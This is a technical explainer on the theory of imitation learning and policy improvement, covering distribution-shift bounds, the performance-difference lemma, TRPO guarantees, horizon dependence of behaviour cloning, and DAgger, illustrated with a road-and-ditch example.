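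Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved the version with δ_D by algebra. In row-vector form, the proof starts from the exact formula

d_L − d_D = γ d_D (P_L − P_D)(I − γP_L)^(−1).

The inverse equals I + γP_L + γ²P_L² + …, and every row of P_L^t sums to 1, so every row of the inverse sums to 1/(1 − γ). Swapping the two policies gives the version with δ_L.

The gap in value per step is at most δ_D/(1 − γ) for every reward between 0 and 1. This follows from the earlier split of the state-action distance into shift, which is at most γδ_D/(1 − γ), and disagreement, which is at most δ_D.

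### The road and the ditch with a discount

Let the learner start on Road, swerve with probability ε = 0.01 and never steer back, so r = 0. After t steps it is still on Road with probability 0.99^t. With γ = 0.99 its discounted share of time in Ditch is

γε/(1 − γ + γε) = 0.0099/0.0199 = 0.4975.

The demonstrator never enters Ditch, so this is also the shift. Disagreement on the demonstrator's states is 0.01 and the amplification factor is 99, so the bound is 0.99, about twice the true shift. In general, if the bound is B, the true shift for this learner is B/(1 + B).

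| γ | Average steps between restarts | Bound on the shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.4975 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.99 | 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.99 | 0.990 |

When B is small, the bound is almost exact, so no factor smaller than γ/(1 − γ) holds for every process. For a fixed γ, the shift goes to 0 as ε does, but the learner is safe only when ε is well below 1 − γ.

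The bound with δ_D must hold for every learner with the same score on the demonstrator's states. If q = 1 and the learner always steers back, the bound at γ = 0.99 is again 0.99, while the true shift is 0.0098.

The bound with δ_L is much worse for the learner that never steers back. Its disagreement on its own states is 0.5025, and multiplying this by 99 gives a useless bound of about 50.

### The performance-difference lemma

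A bound on TV limits the gap in value even for the worst possible reward. In 2002, Kakade and Langford published an exact expression for the gap under a given reward.

Write v_π(s) for the expected total discounted reward from state s under policy π. Let Q_π(s,a) be the expected total if the first action is a and π chooses all later ones. The *advantage* of the action is the difference,

A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − v_π(s).

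It measures how much better or worse taking action a once is than following π. Its average over π's own choices in a state is zero.

Let J(π) = V(π)/(1 − γ) be the total discounted reward from the starting distribution. The *performance-difference lemma* is

J(π_L) − J(π_D) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_L(s) Σ_a π_L(a|s) A_D(s,a).

The gap is an average over the learner's states and actions, but the advantage belongs to the demonstrator.

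To prove it, run the learner and add up γ^t A_D(s_t,a_t) over all steps. On average, each advantage equals

r(s_t,a_t) + γ v_D(s_{t+1}) − v_D(s_t).

The rewards add up to J(π_L). Each state after s_0 appears once as the next state and once as the current one, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so its v_D terms cancel. Only −v_D(s_0) remains, and its average is −J(π_D) because both policies start from the same distribution. Turning the discounted sum over steps into an average over d_L introduces the factor 1/(1 − γ).

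Achiam proves a more general identity, in which any function of the state can replace v_D. The same cancellation then leaves only the average of that function over starting states.

Exchanging the policies gives the same gap as an average over the demonstrator's states of the learner's advantage. The two versions put very different prices on the same mistake. Take γ = 0.99, q = 1 and the learner that never steers back:

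- If the demonstrator takes over after a swerve, it is back on Road after one step in Ditch. The swerve costs 0.99. Sitting still once in Ditch also costs 0.99. The learner disagrees on 0.5025 of its steps, so the total gap is 100 × 0.5025 × 0.99 = 49.75.
- If the learner stays in control, a swerve forfeits all later reward and costs 49.25. The demonstrator never swerves, and by going straight it gains 0.4975 per step over the learner's average choice on Road. The total gap is 100 × 0.4975 = 49.75 again.

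As with the exact formulas for the state distribution, everything depends on who acts after the mistake.

### Guarantees for improving a policy

Reinforcement learning uses the lemma to decide how far to change a policy. As before, the current policy is the demonstrator and the candidate for the next one is the learner. The lemma gives the exact gain, but as an average over states of a policy that has not run yet. Algorithms therefore replace d_L with d_D and maximise a *surrogate*,

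S = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_D(s) Ā(s), where Ā(s) = Σ_a π_L(a|s) A_D(s,a).

The bound on the shift limits the error of this replacement. If A_max is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state, the error is at most 1/(1 − γ) · 2A_max · TV(d_L, d_D), and so

J(π_L) − J(π_D) ≥ S − 2γA_max/(1 − γ)² · δ_D.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states this guarantee and derives a similar one for costs, so that a robot can improve its reward while approximately respecting a safety limit.

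One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the error over an episode, which lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The other is the amplification factor, because a change of policy has that many steps, on average, to push the process into different states before a restart. A_max can contain a third such factor, since with rewards between 0 and 1, a single action can reduce the total reward by almost 1/(1 − γ) if later actions never make up for it.

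The older guarantee uses the largest disagreement in any state, α, instead of the average. Kakade and Langford had proved a bound of this kind for mixtures, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and another policy otherwise. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies:

J(π_L) − J(π_D) ≥ S − 4γA*/(1 − γ)² · α².

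Here A* is the largest absolute advantage of any single action in any state. The guarantee with the average implies this one. The demonstrator's advantage averages to zero over its own choices, so Ā(s) depends only on the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in s, and A_max ≤ 2αA*. Substituting this and δ_D ≤ α gives the constant of Schulman and colleagues.

Improvement can be guaranteed because, for a small change of policy, the surrogate can grow in proportion to α while the penalty grows with α². A small enough step in a good direction must therefore help. But the step has to be very small, because the surrogate is at most 2A*α/(1 − γ). The bound can therefore guarantee a gain only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

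An algorithm can estimate the average disagreement from the data it already has, but not the largest. However, A_max is still a maximum over all states, so using the average solves only part of the problem. The algorithm in Achiam's 2016 paper replaces A_max with a fixed worst-case value (A* in the version described here). The penalty is then proportional to δ_D and, for γ above ½, at least as large as any possible gain, so the algorithm would do best by keeping its current policy. Achiam acknowledges that a worst-case value may make the steps too cautious and suggests using a heuristic value instead, which risks a worse policy.

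Schulman and colleagues also found the theoretical penalty too severe to use. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises an estimate of the surrogate within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one stays below a cap k. They chose the average because a separate constraint for every state was impractical. In their experiments, capping the average worked about as well as capping the largest divergence.

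Achiam and colleagues supplied a guarantee for the average version afterwards. The current policy lies inside its own trust region and has a surrogate of 0, so the exact maximiser has a surrogate of at least 0. Pinsker's inequality limits δ_D to √(k/2). One update can therefore lower total reward by at most

√(2k) · γA_max/(1 − γ)².

With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400 · A_max. Total discounted reward can't exceed 100 when each reward is at most 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless A_max is below about 0.07. The guarantee explains why it is sensible to limit how much the policy changes, but it can't explain how well much larger steps work in practice.

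Some new algorithms still build on this result. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it as the basis for several methods of training language models by reinforcement learning, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses it for agents built on such models.

### What happens as γ approaches 1

A discount γ close to 1 approximates long-run reward, but Zhang and Ross prove that letting γ approach 1 does not give a long-run guarantee. In Proposition 1, they multiply the guarantees of Schulman and colleagues and of Achiam and colleagues by 1 − γ, which turns total reward into reward per step, and show that both then go to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

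For the guarantee with the average, the expression after multiplication is

Σ_s d_D(s) Ā(s) − 2γA_max/(1 − γ) · δ_D.

In an aperiodic unichain process, the state distribution and the advantages approach finite long-run values as γ approaches 1, and so do A_max, δ_D and the first term of the bound. The factor γ/(1 − γ) grows without limit. Unless δ_D or A_max approaches 0, the bound on the loss per step therefore also grows without limit, although the true loss per step can never exceed 1.

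The discounted bound does not account for how quickly the chain mixes. With γ = 0.99, a restart erases the effects of a mistake after 100 steps on average, whether or not the environment would have done so sooner. As restarts become rare, only the chain's mixing can limit the shift in the state distribution.

Putting the information back is easy when the average is over the learner's states. The demonstrator's chain without restarts has its own function g, and the discounted shift is at most

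δ_L · (γg(0) + γ²g(1) + γ³g(2) + …).

Since g never exceeds 1 and its sum is at most 2·t_mix, the amplification factor is at most the smaller of γ/(1 − γ) and 2·t_mix. If the demonstrator's mixing time is finite, this limit stays finite as γ approaches 1. On the road with q = 1, g drops to 0 after one step, so the factor is γ. The bound for the learner that never steers back then falls from about 50 to the exact value, 0.99 × 0.5025 = 0.4975.

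Zhang and Ross's bound replaces γ/(1 − γ) with a factor based on Kemeny's constant. They compared TRPO with a version that optimises average reward, using a simulated half-cheetah, ant and humanoid. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with ten random seeds and scored it by total undiscounted reward. On the half-cheetah, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as the new version. On the humanoid, the new version led by 50.1% when runs could last up to 1,000 steps and by 913% when they could last 10,000.

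Much of that lead seems to come from staying upright, since a run ends when the robot falls. In ten long runs, the humanoid trained on average reward never fell, while the one trained with TRPO fell after a median of 452.5 steps and lasted at most 4,806. TRPO's discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an average of only 20 steps between restarts. Raising it did not reliably help, which Zhang and Ross link to noisier gradient estimates and slower convergence, among other possible causes.

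The experiment doesn't measure how far the state distribution moved after an update. Both algorithms capped the average KL divergence at 0.01, so the collapse of the discounted guarantee can't explain why TRPO did worse.

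## Learning from recorded demonstrations

In many tasks, every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, T, and the learner often has only N recorded episodes of the demonstrator to learn from. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if the learner has an error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states, its total reward is at most T²ε lower than the demonstrator's. Researchers usually concluded that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with T².

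*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound on the gap between the learner's value and the demonstrator's can grow only in proportion to T. The result requires a deterministic demonstrator, a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, and *realizability*, the assumption that the learner's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

### Where the two factors of T come from

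Let ε_t be the probability that the learner and the demonstrator choose different actions at step t, in the states that the demonstrator visits at that step. If either policy is random, pair their choices so that they differ as rarely as possible, which makes ε_t an average TV distance. The error rate ε is the average of ε_t over the T steps, so it is δ_D for a fixed horizon. With J(π) for the expected total reward of an episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

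J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ T²ε.

To prove it, start both policies in the same state, and let the environment respond to both in the same way for as long as they act alike. Until their first disagreement they are in the same state, which is a state on the demonstrator's path. The first disagreement therefore comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. From then on the learner can lose at most the T − t + 1 rewards that remain, so

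J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can err, since the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is at most Tε. The other comes from the loss a single error can cause, which can be the reward of the whole episode. Dividing by T to get the loss per step removes this second factor and leaves an amplification factor of T, where the discounted bound had 1/(1 − γ).

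Sokolov's lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning* (2018) reproduce Ross and Bagnell's proof, which goes step by step and separates runs in which the learner has already made a mistake from those in which it has not. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, got the same quadratic factor at about the same time by looking at whole episodes. Episodes containing a disagreement have a total probability of at most Tε, and each is worth at most T.

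Ross and Bagnell's example of a loss this large has three states. The demonstrator spends one step in a start state and the other T − 1 in a good state. In the start state, the learner takes the wrong action with probability Tε, which puts it in a bad state that it never leaves. The start state accounts for only 1/T of the demonstrator's steps, so the learner's error rate over those steps is exactly ε. The learner loses all T rewards with probability Tε, so its expected loss is T²ε. Both inequalities in the proof become equalities because all the disagreement comes at the first step, when all T rewards are still at stake.

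If errors are spread evenly over the episode, the total loss is about half as large. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program labels a sequence, using its own previous label to predict the next. If the program makes one error per thousand predictions when given the correct previous label, their formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong labels in a sequence of 100. The average would be 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous label.

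The road and the ditch behave in much the same way. The learner starts on Road and swerves with probability ε = 0.001. The table compares a learner that never steers back (r = 0) with one that always gets out of the ditch after one step (r = 1 and q = 1).

| Steps in the episode | Bound, T²ε | Expected steps in Ditch, never steers back | Expected steps in Ditch, recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
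| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 |

At T = 100, a learner that never steers back is still on Road at step t with probability 0.999^(t−1). Summing the probability that it is in Ditch over all 100 steps gives an expected 4.8 steps there. The bound of 10 is higher because it counts every swerve as if it lasted the whole episode, whereas the average swerve comes halfway through. For the learner that recovers at once, which has the same error rate on the recordings, the bound is a hundred times too high.

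### How many demonstrations the learner needs

The three-state example proves that a learner with error rate ε can lose T²ε, but training on recorded demonstrations would never produce that learner. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that behaviour cloning loses nothing on this example after a single demonstration, because every recording contains the correct action for the start state.

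Rajaraman and colleagues asked instead how much the best possible method must lose after N demonstrations. In their setting there are |S| states, and the demonstrator may act differently in the same state at different steps. A learner that copies every recorded action of a deterministic demonstrator can go wrong only in a state that no recording contains at that step. If the demonstrator is in some state with probability x at step t, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − x)^N. The state therefore contributes at most x(1 − x)^N to the expected error, and this is never more than 1/(eN), where e = 2.718. Adding up over states gives an expected ε of at most |S|/(eN), and the quadratic bound turns this into an expected loss of at most

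|S|T²/(eN).

With 20 states, 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, that is still 74 of a possible 100.

When the demonstrator chooses its actions at random, Rajaraman and colleagues have the learner copy the recorded frequency of each action in each state. In any one state, these frequencies converge slowly to the demonstrator's probabilities, at a rate that depends on the number of actions. However, the learner is as likely to overshoot a probability as to undershoot it, and the effects on expected reward cancel on average. Their bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of actions, and it exceeds the bound for a deterministic demonstrator only by a factor of log N.

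No method can do better than order |S|T²/N in general. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues built a process with one common state, many rare states and a dead end that has no reward and no way out. In every state except the dead end, the demonstrator's action leads to a freshly drawn state, and each rare state is drawn with probability 1/(N + 1). Every other action leads to the dead end. At each step, N recordings miss each rare state with probability at least 1/e. When the learner later reaches a state the recordings missed, it can only guess the demonstrator's action, and a wrong guess leaves it without reward for the rest of the episode.

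The lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the demonstrator which action it would take. If the learner takes any other action, it enters the dead end, where it can learn nothing about the other states. It therefore learns the most by following the demonstrator, which gives it exactly the information in a recording.

Knowing the environment's transition probabilities helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case copies the actions in half of the recordings and uses the other half to estimate where the demonstrator goes after it reaches a state that the first half missed. For the missed states, it then picks the actions that reproduce those visits as closely as possible. The expected loss for a deterministic demonstrator is then of order |S|T^1.5/N.

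### Comparing whole episodes

Foster and colleagues avoided the per-step error rate altogether. Let P_D(τ) and P_L(τ) be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner produce an episode τ, the full sequence of states and actions. Let R be the largest possible total reward: R = T if every step can earn 1, and R = 1 if the only reward is for completing the task. For a deterministic demonstrator they proved

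J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ 4R · H²(P_L, P_D),

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. A short argument gives this bound with 1 in place of 4.

Let β be the probability that the learner, left to itself, departs at least once in an episode from what the demonstrator would do. For an episode τ that the demonstrator can produce, let w(τ) be the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to its actions. The demonstrator gives each of them probability 1 and the environment is the same for both, so P_L(τ) = w(τ)P_D(τ). Adding up over these episodes,

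1 − β = Σ_τ P_L(τ) = Σ_τ P_D(τ) w(τ).

The first sum is the probability that the learner completes its own episode without departing from the demonstrator. The second is the probability that the learner would reproduce every action in one of the demonstrator's episodes. The key step in the proof is that these are equal. Average disagreement per step can be 0.01 on the demonstrator's states and 1 on the learner's, as in the long-run example, but the probability of *at least one* disagreement is the same on both. This is because the learner stays on the demonstrator's path until the first disagreement, and later disagreements don't affect this probability.

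The rest takes two lines. The demonstrator's distribution exceeds the learner's by a total of β on the episodes that the demonstrator can produce, so the TV distance between the two is β and the gap in total reward is at most Rβ. And since an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average,

1 − ½H² = Σ_τ P_D(τ) √w(τ) ≤ √(1 − β) ≤ 1 − β/2,

which gives β ≤ H².

For the learner that never steers back, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, β is 0.095 and H² is 0.098. The corresponding bounds on the loss are 9.5 and 9.8, so comparing whole episodes barely improves on the bound of 10 from T²ε for this learner. Comparing whole episodes helps because β shrinks quickly with more recordings.

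### What log-loss cloning learns from N recordings

Log-loss cloning picks, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The environment's own probabilities are the same for every candidate, so this is also the policy under which the recorded episodes are most likely. With realizability, it satisfies

H²(P_L, P_D) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/p)/N

with probability at least 1 − p. Here |Π| is the number of candidates.

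The proof uses the product rule for Hellinger distance. Take a candidate π whose squared distance from the demonstrator is h². For one recorded episode τ, the average of √(P_π(τ)/P_D(τ)) is 1 − h²/2. For N independent recordings, the product of these square roots has an average of (1 − h²/2)^N, which is at most e^(−Nh²/2). If the recordings are at least as likely under π as under the demonstrator's policy, the product is at least 1. A non-negative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m, so this happens with probability at most e^(−Nh²/2). Summing over all candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, no policy with h² above 2 log(|Π|/p)/N fits the recordings as well as the demonstrator's policy. Log-loss cloning picks a policy that fits at least that well, since the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, so the cloned policy's h² is at most 2 log(|Π|/p)/N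 with the same probability.

Together the two results give

J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ 2R log(|Π|/p)/N.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and p = 0.01, the loss is at most 3.7% of R, regardless of episode length. Foster and colleagues' version of the bound has 8 in place of 2, and 2|Π| in place of |Π| inside the logarithm.

The older way to bound the amount of data needed first shows that recordings reduce ε to order log|Π|/N, then multiplies by T to bound the probability β of any error in an episode. Foster and colleagues point out that neither step can be improved separately, but the two steps have opposite worst cases. ε falls as slowly as log|Π|/N when errors come in bursts, for instance because a rare condition lasts for a whole episode. Then ε is nearly as large as β, and multiplying by T is unnecessary. The factor of T is needed when there is at most one error per episode,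 but then ε is only β/T.

The loss need not be logarithmic if Π contains only deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's. Minimising the number of mistakes then brings it to zero on the recordings and achieves the same rate. Foster and colleagues prefer log loss partly because it tolerates imperfect training. If the learner's total log loss per recording exceeds the minimum by c, the bound on the lost value grows only in proportion to Rc, with no factor of T. Their comparison with counting mistakes favours log loss, because they add up the log loss over an episode but average the number of mistakes over its steps. A fixed excess of log loss *per step* would bring back the factor of T.

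### Why both results stand

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the loss must grow with T², and Foster and colleagues proved that it need only grow with T, but the theorems are about different policy classes. If the learner must pick one of |A| actions for each state, there are |A|^|S| possible policies, and log|Π| is |S| log|A|. If it can pick a different action for the same state at each step, log|Π| is T times as large. The table omits constants and the dependence on p, and uses Π₁ for the class of choices available at a single step.

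| Total reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per episode | log\|Π\|/N | T log\|Π₁\|/N |
| Up to 1 per step | T log\|Π\|/N | T² log\|Π₁\|/N |

The lower right entry is the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues proved unavoidable. Their rare states do so much harm because a learner that sees a state at step 3 learns nothing about what the demonstrator does there at step 50. If the demonstrator acted the same way in a given state at every step, N recordings would contain NT opportunities to see that state, and the per-step error would fall by another factor of T.

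Ten recordings of 100 steps contain 1,000 steps on Road and no swerve. A cautious learner with one swerve probability for all steps might set it at one in a thousand. A learner with a separate probability for each step has only ten examples of each, so with the same caution it would set every probability at one in ten. If neither learner ever steers back, the first spends an average of 4.8 of an episode's 100 steps in Ditch, and the second spends 90.

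Neural networks nearly always share parameters across steps, so Foster and colleagues regard the linear case as the relevant one in practice. For networks and other infinite classes, another measure of complexity must replace log|Π|. For instance, if the policies' log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, the loss is of order Rd/N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### What interaction could add

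Foster and colleagues proved that a learner that can question the demonstrator can't, in general, improve on the linear growth in T already achievable from recordings. For any N and T, there is a process with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has an expected loss of at least a constant times T/N. One wrong action in this process adds at most 1 to the loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, so the loss does not come from mistakes that are impossible to recover from.

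A process with two states, one rare and one common, shows how a learner can lose value even if it can ask the demonstrator questions. Each episode starts in the rare state with probability 1/N and stays in its starting state for all T steps. The two candidate policies differ only in the rare state, where each correct action earns 1. With probability of about 1/e, none of N episodes starts in the rare state, and asking questions does not help the learner reach it. The learner must then guess which policy is correct, and is wrong half the time. A wrong guess loses T in one future episode in N on average, so the expected loss is about T/(2eN).

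The theorem rules out an improvement that holds for *every* policy class, but interaction can still help with particular classes. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, having the demonstrator label the states that the learner visits can replace R in the bound with the reward lost to a single recoverable error. This doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, because the dead end in their example makes that loss as large as T.

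Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first choice is random in a very complicated way, while the correction at the second step is simple. A learner that has only recordings must reproduce the complicated choice. A learner that can interact with the demonstrator can get the first step wrong and learn the correction, so the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the first choice is. In another construction, the demonstrator's action in one state would reveal which of two policies it follows, but the demonstrator never visits that state. A learner that deliberately visits it needs only a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

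### Demonstrators that choose at random

With a random demonstrator, the learner has to estimate probabilities, which is slower than finding out which action is correct. Let σ² be the demonstrator's squared advantage, A_D(s,a)², averaged over its own choices at each step and added up over the episode. It measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices make its total reward vary, and never exceeds R². Leaving out constants, Foster and colleagues bound the loss of log-loss cloning by

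√(σ² log(|Π|/p)/N) + R log(N) · log(|Π|/p)/N.

For a deterministic demonstrator σ² is zero, which leaves the earlier rate with an extra factor of log N.

Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin at the first step of an episode with T = 100 steps, and the result decides whether every step earns 1 or 0. With 100 recordings, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 0.05. A learner that copies this share is off by about 5 in total reward, and σ/√N is also 5. If the demonstrator instead tosses a new coin for each step's reward, a learner with parameters shared across steps has 10,000 tosses to learn from and is off by about 0.5.

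In the first case, the error grows in proportion to T, so keeping the total loss below a fixed limit requires a number of recordings that grows with T², even with shared parameters. In the second, the error grows with √T, so the number of recordings needs to grow only with T. More generally, growth with T is also enough if no single action raises or lowers the demonstrator's expected total reward by more than a fixed amount. Foster and colleagues proved that the dependence on σ is unavoidable. In some processes, every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing a constant times σ/√N, even if it is allowed to query the demonstrator.

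Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for random demonstrators shrinks like log(N)/N, which seems too fast but is possible because it bounds the *average* loss. In the coin example, the learner is as likely to end up 5 above the demonstrator as 5 below it, so the average loss is zero although a typical learner is off by 5. Foster and colleagues suspect that this cancellation occurs only in processes with few states and actions, and don't expect it for general policy classes.

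A demonstrator's randomness does no harm when it chooses among equally good actions, because their advantages are all zero and so σ² is zero. Syed and Schapire had found something similar for a deterministic learner that copies a random demonstrator. For an arbitrary demonstrator, they guarantee a loss of at most 2√ε·T², where ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the learner's prediction misses the recorded action. For a demonstrator whose value is within Δ of the best possible, the bound is 4εT³ + Δ. The ε term in this second bound shrinks faster as ε falls, so a good demonstrator takes fewer recordings to copy, but it also grows faster with the horizon T.

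### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the claim about horizons by training learners on episodes of different lengths. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari game with nine actions, the demonstrator was an existing network that plays from screen images. In both tasks, the demonstrator always took its most likely action. The learner had the same architecture as the demonstrator, which guarantees realizability, but started from new random weights. The researchers rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average total was at most 1 for every episode length.

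As the episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, the loss for a given number of recordings stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Because of the rescaling, a constant loss here means the loss in the original reward grows in proportion to T. The fall in BeamRider is compatible with the theory, which gives only an upper bound. Foster and colleagues suggest that the loss fell because longer recordings contain more examples.

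The text-generation task was to complete a sequence of three types of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. The demonstrator and learner were both small GPT-2-style language models with six layers and 96 hidden dimensions. A valid sequence earned a reward of 1. Here the loss increased with the length of the sequence. It also increased slightly with length in a fourth task, in which a toy car dodges obstacles.

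Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the policy class. Longer bracket sequences require a more complicated demonstrator, so the quantity that stands in for log|Π| grows with T. They measured complexity roughly, by multiplying the sizes of the demonstrator's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose clearly with length for the brackets and much less for the car. This evidence is plausible but indirect. If a more complicated policy class can always explain a rise in the loss, only tasks like Walker2d, where the demonstrator is the same for every length, can test the theory.

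### When the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy

All the linear bounds assume realizability, which the experiments satisfied by construction. Without it, the bound depends on the horizon again. If the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε_apx on the demonstrator's states, Foster and colleagues show that cloning by counting mistakes loses up to a constant times RT(log(|Π|/p)/N + ε_apx), and that this bound is tight in general. More recordings reduce the log(|Π|/p)/N term but not ε_apx.

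Log loss also has a guarantee without the factor of T. It measures misspecification on whole episodes, using the χ² divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to that of the best policy in the class, which is the sum of P_D(τ)²/P_L(τ) minus 1. But this divergence can itself grow with the horizon. If a tremor in the steering makes every learner in the class swerve from Road with probability at least 0.001 per step, and none ever steers back, the best learner has an error rate ε of 0.001 per step. Over an episode of 100 steps, its χ² divergence is 0.105, so with R = 100 the guarantee cannot fall below about 10, the same as T²ε. The actual loss stays at 4.8 steps however many recordings there are.

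Realizability often fails because the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. A common method in robotics is to train a demonstrator in a simulator, where it has access to the exact state, and then train a learner that sees only camera images to copy it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this method on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. They first checked whether recent images determine the state. Errors in predicting the state from these images persisted, especially early in an episode, though they note that imperfect training could also be the cause.

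Song and colleagues bound the resulting misspecification by a sum over steps. Suppose the learner forms the best possible belief about the state from everything it has seen so far, draws a state from this belief, and does what the demonstrator would do there. If the most likely state has probability m, the draw is wrong with probability at most 2(1 − m). The TV distance between the two distributions over episodes is then at most the sum of 2(1 − m) over all steps, averaged over the learner's episodes. If m is 0.999 at each of 100 steps, the bound is 0.2. If m is 0.99, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because TV distance is never more than 1.

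In the theoretical model, copying a demonstrator can compete with reinforcement learning from images when the environment responds predictably, but random responses can leave an error that the learner cannot remove. In the experiments, copying became less competitive as motor noise increased. Training the demonstrator with extra motor noise sometimes helped, which suggests that the demonstrator that performs the task best is not always the best one to copy.

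*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the factor of T under misspecification comes from the data or from the training method. It studies next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, in which a model learns to predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it. This is behaviour cloning with log loss, and the results extend to imitation learning in general. The recordings contain enough information for some method to amplify misspecification error by only a constant factor, whatever the horizon. A more robust version of next-token prediction achieves a factor proportional to the horizon, up to logarithms, and no next-token objective can improve on proportional growth. With a misspecified class, some of the dependence on the horizon therefore comes from training on one step at a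 time.

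## Having the demonstrator label the states the learner visits

If a demonstrator never leaves the road, recordings of its driving can't teach a learner how to get out of a ditch. We can instead let the learner drive and ask the demonstrator what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. With these labels, we can measure δ_L, the disagreement between the two on the states the learner visits, and train the learner to reduce it. In a process that never ends, the shift in the state distribution is at most δ_L times a factor that depends only on the environment and the demonstrator. A similar bound holds for episodes of T steps.

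### Forward training and DAgger

*Forward training*, from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, builds a separate policy for each step of the episode. The first policy copies the demonstrator in the starting states. The learner then uses this policy for one step, the demonstrator labels the states the learner reaches, and the second policy copies those labels. The third policy trains on the states that the first two lead to, and so on up to step T. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will be used on, because policies for later steps can't change that distribution. But a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained in order, and the learner can't complete an episode until the last one is ready.

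DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011. It trains one policy for all steps:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy for some episodes.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would have taken in each state visited.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain on everything.
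5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In an optional variant, the demonstrator also chooses the action on a random fraction of steps, and this fraction shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they may spend their episodes in states that later policies never reach.

On the road with q = 1, a learner that swerves with probability 0.001 and never steers back reaches Ditch in about one of every eleven 100-step episodes. The demonstrator labels that state "steer back". Once the learner has copied this label, its expected time in Ditch falls from 4.8 steps per episode to 0.1, even if it swerves as often as before.

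### The cost of one wrong action

Let u be the most total reward that a single wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes every action after it. A bound on this cost is known as *recoverability*. For a deterministic demonstrator, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ u · T · δ_L.

The proof hands control from the learner to the demonstrator one step later at a time. Let J_k be the expected total reward when the learner acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Then J_0 is the demonstrator's value and J_T the learner's, so

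J(π_D) − J(π_L) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{T−1} − J_T).

Consider the term J_{t−1} − J_t. In both runs the learner acts up to step t − 1, so the state at step t is one that the learner reaches by itself. In both runs the demonstrator acts from step t + 1 onwards. The runs differ only in who acts at step t. If the learner chooses the demonstrator's action, nothing changes, and if it chooses another, the loss is at most u. The term is therefore at most u times the probability of disagreement at step t, and these probabilities add up to Tδ_L. (For a demonstrator that chooses at random, u has to bound the difference in total reward between any two actions.)

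The demonstrator takes over only in the analysis. The real learner keeps making mistakes, but the sum counts each one at the step where it occurs. The T²ε bound for cloning instead treated the rest of the episode as lost after the first disagreement.

Ross and colleagues note that when the demonstrator's chain mixes fast, u stays bounded however long the episode is. We can get a constant bound from the function g in the long-run argument. A wrong action reduces the reward by at most 1 immediately and may leave the process in a different state. With the demonstrator in control from then on, the expected rewards on the following steps differ by at most g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, which sum to at most 2·t_mix. So u is at most 2·t_mix + 1, and the loss per step is at most (2·t_mix + 1)·δ_L, the same bound as for a process that never ends.

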